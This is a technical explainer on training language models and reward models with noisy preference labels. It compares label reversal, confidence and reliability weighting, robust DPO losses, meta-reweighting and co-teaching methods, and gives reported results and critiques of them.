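Reversing a label can recover information that dropping the pair would lose, but reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If a share $q$ are wrong, the average push towards the better responses after the reversal is $2q-1$ times what it would be if every label were correct. That is a fifth if 60% of the original labels were wrong, and four-fifths if 90% were.

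A single judge's disagreement is rarely enough to justify reversing a label. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and a judge that is right 80% of the time disagrees with a label. Even if the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, the label is as likely to be right as wrong. If a second independent judge of the same accuracy also disagrees with it, the probability that the label is wrong rises to 80%.

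Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, used several existing reward models to clean five public datasets for a reward model that takes both text and images as input. The existing models vote on each pair, and their votes give a score that estimates how strongly they support its label. A negative score means that they contradict the label overall. Among the pairs with negative scores, the researchers reversed the labels on the half with the lowest scores.

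They then check every pair, reversed or not, with their own reward model and keep the pairs where the model agrees with the label. For the rest, several multimodal language models compare the responses in both orders. The researchers relabel each of these pairs by majority vote and discard ties. They train the reward model on the resulting data and repeat these steps.

The reward model trained only on the researchers' own initial data had an accuracy of 79.4% on three test sets combined. Adding the five public datasets without cleaning lowered this to 75.5%, while adding the cleaned versions raised it to 80.5%. On the smallest test set, of 170 pairs, the model trained with the uncleaned data scored higher (92.9% against 89.4%). The experiment tested the cleaning process as a whole and did not measure the effect of the reversals separately.

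The rule reverses half of the pairs with negative scores, regardless of how many labels are wrong. If 10% of pairs have a negative score, it reverses 5% of the dataset, whether most of those labels are wrong or the reward models share a bias. The later check offers limited protection, because a reward model with the same bias will agree with the reversed label. Before reversing any labels, a developer can have people judge a random sample of the pairs the rule selects. If the lower end of the confidence interval for the share of wrong labels is below 50%, it is safer to drop or soften those labels.

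## Giving each pair its own training weight

A developer who cannot tell whether a label is wrong can still limit how much the pair counts. If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary DPO loss on pair $i$, the weighted loss over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i.$$

A weight of 0 drops the pair, a weight of 1 keeps its full effect, and a weight in between shrinks its gradient without changing the gradient's direction. The weight can come from the judge's confidence in the label, from the loss or margin of the model being trained on that pair, or from a test of whether training on the pair improves results on other data.

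### Weights from the judge's confidence

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, which Afzali and colleagues published in March 2026, takes the weight from the small judge that labels the pairs. The judge scores both responses and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. If $\Delta$ is the margin between the scores, the weight is

$$w = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1.$$

A margin of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a margin of 2 gives 0.76. Since $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the judge's confidence, the weight equals the estimated chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong.

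The idea came from a filtering experiment. Afzali and colleagues trained judges of 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and had them label the other 70% for larger models. They then tried keeping only the most confident 30% of those pairs. To score a trained model, they counted how often a separate reward model preferred its response to one from the same model before DPO. The results on HH-RLHF were:

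| Training labels | OPT 1.3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Judge's labels, all pairs | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| Judge's labels, most confident 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Judge's labels, all pairs, weighted | 69.9% | 75.2% |

Weighting beat filtering, and it needed no threshold. In a further test, the rival models were trained on every human label in the dataset, including those the judge had learned from. The weighted models still won seven of eight comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. They lost only with OPT 1.3B on HH-RLHF, scoring 69.9% against 71.9%.

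These figures are uncertain because each comes from a single training run. Elsewhere, the paper gives 71.5% and 71.1%, instead of 64.4% and 61.8%, for what appear to be the same two models trained on human labels. That difference of 7 to 9 points is as large as most of the gains. The judges matched only about 63% of the human labels on HH-RLHF. The judges' labels may be more consistent than people's, but the evaluator is also a model and may favour the same kinds of response. The gains over Tao and Li's unweighted method disappeared for the largest Qwen model (14 billion parameters), and some of the gains on smaller models came from a more accurate judge.

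A cleaner test of the weight replaced it with plain $\sigma(\Delta)$, which never falls below 0.5. The average over three datasets dropped from 72.7% to 69.4%, so giving the least certain pairs a weight near zero seems to help.

A weight that always lies between 0 and 1 is not necessarily accurate, though Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated for that reason. In the earlier example, a label that the overconfident judge gives with a confidence of 0.96 would get a weight of 0.92. Recalibration lowers the confidence to 0.81 and the weight to 0.62. It therefore changes how much each pair counts in training, although it makes no difference to a percentile cut.

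### How a weight differs from a soft label

A soft label can express the same doubt. Let $c$ be the judge's confidence and $u$ the trainee's margin for the marked winner. The gradient weights are

$$\text{weighted hard label: } (2c-1)\,\sigma(-u), \qquad \text{soft label: } c - \sigma(u).$$

At $u = 0$ both equal $c - \tfrac12$, so the first training step is identical. After that they part:

| Trainee's margin | Weighted, judge's margin 2 | Soft, judge's margin 2 | Weighted, judge's margin 0.2 | Soft, judge's margin 0.2 |
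|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.33 |

Training on the soft label widens the trainee's margin until it matches the judge's, and narrows it if it goes beyond that point. Training on the weighted hard label keeps widening the margin indefinitely, only more slowly.

On a near-tie, a soft label of 0.55 trains the trainee to treat the responses as about equally good and penalizes any wider margin. With a weight of 0.10, the pair has little influence, so the trainee learns the margin mostly from other pairs. Soft labels therefore suit ambiguous pairs, where the responses really are about equally good, while weights suit hard pairs, where the judge can't tell which response is better.

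In a large group of similar pairs, the wrong labels keep the trainee's margin $m$ for the better response from growing without limit, as they do in ordinary DPO. If the judge is calibrated, the average gradient with respect to $m$ is zero when $\sigma(m) = c$.

### Weights from the trainee's own ranking

The trainee's margin is available at every step without another judge. Ordinary DPO already weights pairs by this margin, but it gives the largest gradients to the pairs whose labels most contradict the trainee, which is risky when labels are noisy. Several methods counter this with a second factor that shrinks as the contradiction grows.

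Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, do it by changing how the loss combines the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

The gradient of this loss multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by a weight proportional to $\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}$. With $\beta' = 1$, a pair that the trainee ranks against its label, with $u = -1$, gets 37% of the weight of a pair with $u = 1$, which it ranks in agreement with its label. With $\beta' = 0.5$, it gets 14%. At $\beta' = 1$, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss from the previous section.

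The method's name, distributionally robust DPO, is a little misleading. Distributionally robust optimisation normally trains against the worst plausible reweighting of the data, which gives more weight to high-loss examples. Wu and colleagues also describe their method as a worst case, but their formula gives more weight to pairs that the model being trained fits well. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does use the worst case, to prepare a model for a different mix of prompts. This approach can give mislabelled pairs more weight, because they tend to have high losses. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) confines the uncertainty to the preference labels and treats the prompts and responses as reliable.

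Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine a gentler loss with filtering. Their loss mixes DPO with the sigmoid loss, and its gradient weight is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(u)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 14$, the main setting, the weight is about 1 at a margin of zero, 0.87 at −1 and 0.39 at −3. It never falls below 0.25 on a contradicted pair, so a hard pair with a correct label still influences training.

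Liang and colleagues derive the filtering step by minimising the weighted loss over both the model and the weights, with each weight between 0 and 1 and their sum fixed. The best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest, which is small-loss selection. The method therefore alternates between training the model and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. For each dropped prompt, the model writes new responses. The method pairs them with the two original responses, always marks the original as better, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. The assumption that the original is better becomes doubtful once the model writes better responses than the dataset contains.

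For Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 comparing its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, the win rates were:

| Labels flipped | DPO | New loss | Plus filtering | Plus new responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 86.3% | 88.1% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in this table the loss contributes more at 40% noise. On TL;DR, the full method raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from 56.8% to 78.8% with no added flips. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by only 14 points on the same dataset, so much of that 22-point gain probably has little to do with wrong labels.

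### A reliability weight that can reverse a label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) allows a pair's weight to reverse its label as well as cancel its influence. It uses the same loss as flipping-aware DPO, with a reliability $w = 1-\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. A reliability of 1 keeps the label as given, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses the label. The method estimates $w$ separately for every pair rather than predicting it from features such as length. Without a restriction on $w$, the best fit would set it to 0 for every pair whose label contradicts the model being trained, which would make the data agree with the model.

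They prevent this with a penalty on $v = -\log w$:

$$\varrho(v) = \begin{cases}\lambda v - \dfrac{v^2}{2a}, & v \le a\lambda\\[4pt] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2}, & v > a\lambda.\end{cases}$$

The initial slope $\lambda$ keeps $w$ at 1 when the trainee agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. The slope then falls to zero, which limits the penalty for a full reversal.

In practice, the developer sets two numbers. The cut is how far a margin must go against the label before the pair loses weight, measured in units of the margins' typical spread. The saturation weight, $e^{-a\lambda}$, determines whether labels can be reversed. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, repeated updates reverse labels that the trainee contradicts by more than 1.87 units and weaken those it contradicts by 1 to 1.87 units. With the same cut and a saturation weight of 0.005, no label reverses and no reliability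 falls below 0.61.

Luo and colleagues first simulated preferences that depend on a weighted sum of known features, flipped 10–40% of the labels, and measured the error in the estimated preferences. They tuned every method on clean labels.

| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| One flip rate for all pairs | 0.385 | 0.530 |
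| Reliability weights | 0.381 | 0.526 |

Giving each pair its own weight hardly improved on using a single flip rate in the same kind of loss, but it was more useful for finding flipped labels. When only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 could have flipped labels, the method caught 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong. But a simple regression that drops the worst-fitting pairs did about as well, with 94% of the flips caught and 95% of flagged labels wrong.

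With the reversal setting, the method reversed 27% of the flipped labels when flips could occur at any margin above 1.5, and 85% when they occurred only above 4.5. Of the labels it reversed, 98–99% had been wrong. No method can reliably identify flips in close pairs. If flipped and correct labels were equally common, even someone who knew the true margin $m$ would have probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$ of misjudging whether a single label had flipped, which approaches one half as the margin shrinks.

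For language models, Luo and colleagues used the setting that never reverses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs. A reward model then compared the results with DPO trained on unflipped labels:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
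| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

At 20% noise, the weights flagged only 31% of the flipped labels, although they appear to make the model immune to flips. Of the labels they flagged, 60% were correct, so reversing them all would have added errors. PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, did equally well even though it applied its corrections to flipped and correct labels alike. Much of both methods' success probably comes from limiting how closely the model fits any one pair. Both also ranked clean test pairs less accurately than DPO did, by about 4 points at 30% noise. After only one epoch, when the trainee's margins were less informative, both still performed steadily worse as the noise rose.

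### Weights on single tokens

A pair's weight treats every word in a response alike, although a bad answer can contain good sentences. In *PORT*, published in November 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues weight each token position separately. They rank all the token probabilities in a training batch from 0 to 1. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks of the chosen and rejected responses' tokens at position $t$, the weight on that position's log-probability difference is

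$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}.$$

A token position gets a lower weight when the model being trained assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. If the rejected token has a rank of 0.9 and the chosen one has a rank of 0.3, the weight is 1.25.

With 30% of the labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with simulated feedback, Llama 2 7B reached a win rate of 67.6% with PORT, 64.8% with the best rival, a filtering method, and 56.8% with DPO. For Qwen 3 4B, PORT (53.6%) and the same filtering method (53.8%) were about level. On HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped, 53% of responses were safe with PORT, 48% with distributionally robust DPO and 38% with DPO.

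These gains are better established than their cause. Multiplying every token's difference by 1.5 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by half, so part of the improvement could come from a different $\beta$. The method also compares tokens only by position. Two answers may both begin "The capital of Australia is", but once their wording diverges, the twentieth token of one has no particular relation to the twentieth token of the other.

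For uniform random flips, Zhu and colleagues' proof that reweighting reduces the bias in the gradient requires the noise rate to exceed the average of $\sigma(-m)$ over the clean pairs. That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so the condition fails for any noise rate below 50%. At 20% noise, it holds once typical margins $m$ reach about 1.4. This is a reason to begin with ordinary DPO and add weights later, as Luo and colleagues do after the first 7% of updates.

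### Testing the weights on other data

A trainee that shares its judge's mistakes will give those mistakes full weight. Learning to reweight brings in outside evidence through a two-level optimisation, in which the inner level trains the model and the outer level adjusts the weights. Each update has three steps:

1. Take a trial step on the weighted training batch, from parameters $\theta$ to $\hat\theta = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i \nabla\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
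2. Measure an outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ at $\hat\theta$, for example the DPO loss on a trusted set.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the outer loss, return to $\theta$, and take the real step with the new weights.

The effect of a small increase in one pair's weight follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

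A pair gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradient on the trusted outer data, and loses weight if the two conflict. Suppose the outer data contains several pairs in which a short correct answer beats a fluent wrong one. The mislabelled Titanic pair pushes the model the other way, so its weight falls.

Ren and colleagues introduced this procedure for image classifiers in 2018, using a small set of correctly labelled images as the outer data. Their method computed new weights for every batch. Meta-Weight-Net later trained a small network to turn an example's loss into a weight, so that what it learned on one batch carried over to the next.

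Qu, Li and Yuan applied the idea to DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026). Their weighting network takes the sum and difference of the two responses' implicit rewards as input. Computing a separate gradient for every pair would take a lot of computation, so they shift the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the outer gradient and measure how each pair's loss changes. They also train only a small set of added parameters.

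They replace the trusted set with a consistency test, so no step needs a trusted label. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back to get a reworded version, and leave the responses unchanged. If the trainee prefers one response with a confidence of at least 0.6 under the original prompt, the outer loss rewards it for preferring the same response under the reworded prompt.

Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random and trained Llama 2 7B. These are the shares of 800 prompts on which GPT-5.1 preferred each model's response to that of ordinary DPO, with ties not counted as wins:

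| Weighting | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped | HH-RLHF, 20% flipped | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust DPO | 55.4% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight, $\sigma(u)$ | 55.0% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 37.5% |
| Learned from trusted labels | 52.8% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 39.0% |
| Learned from reworded prompts | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 40.6% |

The top two rows are close, as expected, because distributionally robust DPO with $\beta' = 1$ also weights pairs in proportion to $\sigma(u)$. Learned weights helped most on TL;DR at 40% noise. At 20% noise, their advantage depended on the confidence threshold. The win rate was 61.6% with a threshold of 0.6, but fell to 54.6% with 0.55 and 50.9% with 0.7.

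The learned weights also show when the method has too little information to identify flipped labels. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups.

Random flips are an easier test for a consistency objective than systematic bias. A trainee that always prefers the longer response will do so however the prompt is worded, so the outer loss would not detect the bias. Only trusted labels that do not share the bias can reveal it, and they must also cover the right topics. Qu and colleagues suggest that an unrepresentative trusted set may explain why real labels did no better than reworded prompts in their tests.

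### Confident errors and the effective sample size

Pairs whose wrong label looks certain do the most damage to any of these methods. Afzali and colleagues list some examples that their judge got wrong by the human standard. In one, a user asks what to do about red ant stings, and the judge's choice gets a weight of 0.96. In another, a user wants to avoid paying taxes, and the judge's choice gets a weight of 0.9999, although both responses are short, confused remarks about downloading something.

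In the five-bin example from the section on thresholds, confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 give weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the judge is calibrated, wrong labels make up 25% of the pairs but only 17% of the total weight. Under uniform flips, they make up 25% of both. When 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are systematic errors with a confidence of 0.95, wrong labels make up 40% of the pairs and 43% of the weight.

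Weighting also costs data, even though no pair disappears. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would produce the same amount of random variation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Ten pairs with equal weights have an effective size of 10. If one pair has a weight of 1 and the other nine have weights of 0.1, the effective size is $1.9^2/1.09 \approx 3.3$. If the heavy pair is mislabeled, more than half of the total weight is on a wrong label.

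In the five-bin example, the effective size is about 7,600 of the 10,000 pairs. With the 17% error share, the rough measure used earlier, $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, gives the equivalent of 3,300 clean pairs, compared with 2,500 for the unweighted data and 2,940 for the best threshold. For a calibrated judge, no other weights do better by this measure. This is because a pair's average signal is proportional to $2c-1$, and the ratio of squared signal to random variation is highest when the weights are proportional to the signal, as they are in Afzali and colleagues' formula. Under uniform flips, the same weights reduce the equivalent number of clean pairs from 2,500 to about 1,900.

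A calibrated judge can also lose its calibration during training. Afzali and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write new responses as it trained, and used the small judge to label them. On HH-RLHF, the trained model scored 55.1% with confidence weights and 56.3% without. Replacing the judge with a dedicated reward model raised the score to 85.3%. The new responses no longer resembled the ones the judge had learned from, and the judge's confidence did not reveal the problem.

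A developer can check for both kinds of failure before training. On the trusted set, wrongly labelled pairs should have a clearly smaller share of the total weight than their share of the pairs, both overall and within each topic. If the effective sample size is a small fraction of the dataset, capping the largest weights will raise it and limit the damage from any one confident mistake.

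## Letting a second model choose the training pairs

A model that weights or filters its own training pairs tends to favour labels that repeat its mistakes. A developer can instead train two models side by side and let each one choose the other's training pairs. Researchers first used this method to train image classifiers on wrongly labelled pictures, and since 2025 they have applied it to preference labels. How well it works depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

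### Why wrong labels tend to have high losses

Small-loss selection relies on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they memorised the random ones. A correct label usually follows a pattern that many other images share, so those images all help the network learn it. The network has to memorise each random label separately, which takes longer. Wrong labels therefore tend to have higher losses early in training.

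A single model could use this to clean its own data by dropping the highest-loss pairs in each batch. But training on a wrong label lowers its loss, which makes the model more likely to keep it the next time. Suppose the cut is at a loss of 0.65, and the model favours the wrong response in a flipped pair by a margin of 0.2. The loss is 0.60, so the model keeps the pair. Training then raises the margin to 1 and lowers the loss to 0.31, further below the cut. A correctly labelled pair that the model ranks the wrong way by 0.2 has a loss of 0.80, so the model drops it, learns nothing from it and will probably drop it again.

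### Co-teaching

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to break this cycle. It trains two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 images:

1. Network A calculates its loss on every image and picks the share $R$ with the lowest losses.
2. Network B does the same with its own losses.
3. A trains on B's pick, and B trains on A's.

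If A wrongly keeps a mislabelled image, the image goes to B, which may not have made the same mistake. The kept share falls during the first few epochs:

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right).$$

Here $T$ is the epoch, $T_k$ is 10, and $\tau$ is the final share of the data to drop, which the researchers set to the noise rate. At 45% noise, the networks use nearly all the data at first and 55% of it from the tenth epoch on. Wrong labels do little harm early on, because the networks have not yet begun to memorise them.

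The researchers tested two kinds of error. In one, all the wrong labels for a class name the same other class. In the other, they are spread at random over all the other classes. The test accuracies were:

| Dataset and errors | No selection | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 45% to one other class | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
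| CIFAR-10, 50% at random | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% at random | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

Exchanging picks helped most when all the wrong labels for a class were the same other class. This case is also the closest to preference data, where the only possible wrong label is the other response. At 45% noise of this kind, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 55 to 45. With 20% random errors, a method that corrects the loss using estimated error rates reached 84.6%, slightly better than co-teaching.

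Accuracy was sensitive to the share of data dropped. On MNIST with 45% noise, dropping 45% of each batch gave 87.6% accuracy. Dropping 56% raised this to 97.9%, but dropping 68% lowered it to 69.5%, probably because too little data remained.

### Keeping the two networks different

The two networks become more alike as they train. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between the networks' predictions on MNIST and found that it gradually closed. Once the networks agree on everything, each is in effect choosing its own training examples again. The researchers' variant, Co-teaching+, first discards every example on which the two networks predict the same class. Each network then picks its lowest-loss examples from the rest for the other to train on.

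With preference pairs, this rule would train each model mostly on labels that contradict its own ranking. If two models disagree about a pair, the label matches one model's ranking and contradicts the other's. The model whose ranking matches the label has the lower loss, so it picks the pair, and the other model trains on it. Under DPO, a flipped label does the most damage when it contradicts the ranking of the model being trained.

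*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps the doubtful examples but discards their labels. It trains two networks and models each one's losses as a mixture of two bell curves, one for low losses and one for high, which gives every image a probability of being correctly labelled. If that probability is below 0.5, the average of the two networks' predictions replaces the label. Each network trains on the other's split between trusted and doubtful images. For preference pairs, the equivalent would be to give each doubtful pair a soft label based on both models' predictions.

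The same work shows that losses can stop being informative. Li and colleagues changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels to similar classes, such as deer to horse. After ten epochs of ordinary training, the network had fitted so many of the wrong labels that most losses were close to zero, and the two bell curves could not separate correct labels from wrong ones. A penalty on confident predictions spread the losses out again. A judge with a consistent bias could cause the same problem in preference data, because its errors also follow a pattern that a network can learn early.

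### Collaborative Reward Modeling

Zhang, Jing and colleagues adapted co-teaching to preference labels in Collaborative Reward Modeling, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They train two reward models, in most experiments both built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, for two epochs:

1. At the start of each epoch, one of the models scores every pair. The researchers sort the pairs by the margin in favour of the marked winner, widest first.
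2. In each batch, each reward model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each model trains on the other's pick.
4. After training, the researchers keep whichever model does better on held-out pairs.

The share of each batch to drop stays fixed throughout. It was 20% for data with no added flips or 20% flips, and 30% for data with 40% flips. For real data, the researchers suggest relabelling a random 5% to estimate the noise rate.

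The sorting is meant to keep the two models at a similar level before they reach the difficult pairs, so that a weaker model doesn't pass its errors to the other. It also changes what the selection removes, because flipped labels tend to have negative margins and so collect in the last batches. The models still drop 30% of each batch, although nearly every label may be right in an early batch and most may be wrong in a late one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from postponing the wrong labels rather than removing them.

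The researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 pairs. They tested all of them on RewardBench, and the first two also on held-out pairs from their own datasets. The average accuracies over these five tests were:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| cDPO loss | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
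| Robust DPO loss | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO loss | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| Collaborative Reward Modeling | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

With 40% of labels flipped, all three robust losses did worse on average than the standard model. One of the standard model's scores is probably a copying error, because in every category its RewardBench results for UltraFeedback with 40% flips match its results for HH-RLHF with no flips. Without that test, the standard model still averages more, at 61.9% compared with 58.3–60.3% for the robust losses. Robust DPO did much better at 40% noise in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which tuned each method's settings and compared written responses.

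With 40% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, Collaborative Reward Modeling beat the standard model by 9.9 points on RewardBench but by only 1.1 on HH-RLHF's test pairs. Errors in those test labels limit how well any method can score on them. The RewardBench gain came mainly from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, while accuracy on safety fell from 71.2% to 68.9%.

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the RewardBench accuracies after training on HH-RLHF:

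| Version | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model selecting for itself | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| One model, sorting only | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models exchanging picks, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Self-selection performed worst of the altered versions. With 40% of labels flipped, it reached 67.56%, compared with 74.36% for the full method. Both versions train on low-loss pairs, so training on easy pairs cannot explain the difference. However, most of the full method's improvement came from sorting. A single model that saw the pairs in order and dropped none gained 7.1 of the 9.9 points, and adding the second model and the exchange gained the other 2.9.

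Two reward models did better when they exchanged picks than when they were trained separately and their scores combined. With no added label flips, the combined scores of the separately trained models were 68.8% accurate, while the two models that exchanged picks reached 76.4% and 77.6% individually.

When 40% of the labels were flipped, dropping 30% of each batch worked best. Accuracy was 69.8% when the models dropped either 10% or 40%. The best drop rate was below the noise rate, whereas in Han and colleagues' MNIST test it was above. How the models sort the pairs could explain this, because a high drop rate discards many correct labels in the early batches.

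The method also works with DPO, where the two models are language models that sort the pairs by implicit reward margin and select them by DPO loss. Zhang, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses with reference answers and counted ties as half a win. Over three tasks and three noise levels, their method had an average win rate of 76.3%, compared with 71.6% for the best alternative, Robust DPO. On TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, the two co-trained models scored 61% and 63%, while ordinary DPO scored 46.5%.

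### Three reward models for robot training

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) used three reward models to train simulated robot arms. Each preference label records which of two short clips of the robot's behaviour is closer to completing the task. In every batch, the first reward model picks training pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each picks the 60% of pairs with the lowest losses. The robot also learns from one to three expert demonstrations of the task.

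When 40% of the labels were flipped on a button-pressing task, training without a filter failed completely. The three-model exchange succeeded in about 40% of attempts. Adding a single demonstration raised this to about 90%, so a small amount of reliable data helped at least as much as the filter. On a hammering task with the same noise rate, about 80% of the labels that passed the filter were correct, up from 60% before filtering. Letting each reward model select its own pairs worked less well than the exchange but better than no filter.

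Huang and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. It was wrong on 36.4% of pairs in a drawer-opening task, but the full method still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks its error rate was as high as 50%, no better than chance, and the method performed poorly.

### When two models share their errors

The case for a second model assumes that it will not keep the same wrong labels as the first. Let $q$ be the share of wrong labels that each model keeps, and $\rho$ the correlation between their mistakes. The share that both models keep is

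$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and each model keeps 30% of them:

| Correlation | Wrong labels both keep | Wrong labels only one keeps | Wrong labels neither keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 18 | 84 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 42 | 119 |
| 1 (identical) | 60 | 0 | 140 |

Each model receives 60 wrong labels from its partner in every row, so the exchange does not immediately reduce their number, but it affects which ones the models are likely to keep later. When both models keep a wrong label, both train on it and become more likely to keep it again. There are 18 such labels if the models' errors are independent and 60 if they are identical, in which case the exchange is the same as self-selection.

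Bias makes this worse. Suppose 100 wrong labels are random and another 100 come from a judge that prefers long answers. If both models learn that preference, each might keep 90 of the biased labels. Even if their remaining mistakes were independent, both would keep about 81 of the biased labels but only 9 of the random ones.

Research on image classifiers suggests that different networks make more independent errors when the labels are random. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared networks and concluded that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a similar result, that deeper layers are more alike across networks that generalise than across networks that memorise. Two networks are therefore likely to memorise different random flips but learn the same consistent bias.

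Reward models also differ in useful ways when the noise is random. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used several reward models to choose the best of many responses. With 25% label noise, ranking responses by their average score eventually selected worse ones, while ranking them by the lowest score any model gave them did not. Using the lowest score helps only if at least one model gives a low score to a bad response that the others overrate.

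Two models can also reject the same correct labels. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for one epoch from different random starts and found that many images were consistently easy or hard. A second network would therefore drop many of the same hard images. The same could happen with hard preference pairs, and it may be one reason Collaborative Reward Modeling lost accuracy on Chat Hard at 40% noise.

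Two copies of one language model differ less than two randomly initialised image classifiers, because they share everything learned in pretraining. Reward models usually get a new scoring layer with random weights, but DPO adds none. If both DPO models start from the same checkpoint, every pair has the same loss at first, so the losses give no basis for choosing between pairs. If the models also train on the same batches and break ties in the same way, they receive identical updates and never diverge. A developer can prevent this by first training each model briefly on a different random part of the data.

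A trusted set can show whether the models differ enough. Suppose it contains 40 wrong labels and each model would keep 12 of them. If their errors were independent, both models would keep about 4 of the same wrong labels. If they share 10 or 11, the second model adds little protection.

### Pairing different kinds of model

Models from different developers might make more independent errors. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested this with Llama and Qwen reward models trained on HH-RLHF without added flips. The RewardBench accuracies were:

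| Size | Two Llama models | Two Qwen models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 77.6% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| 7–8 billion parameters | 81.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

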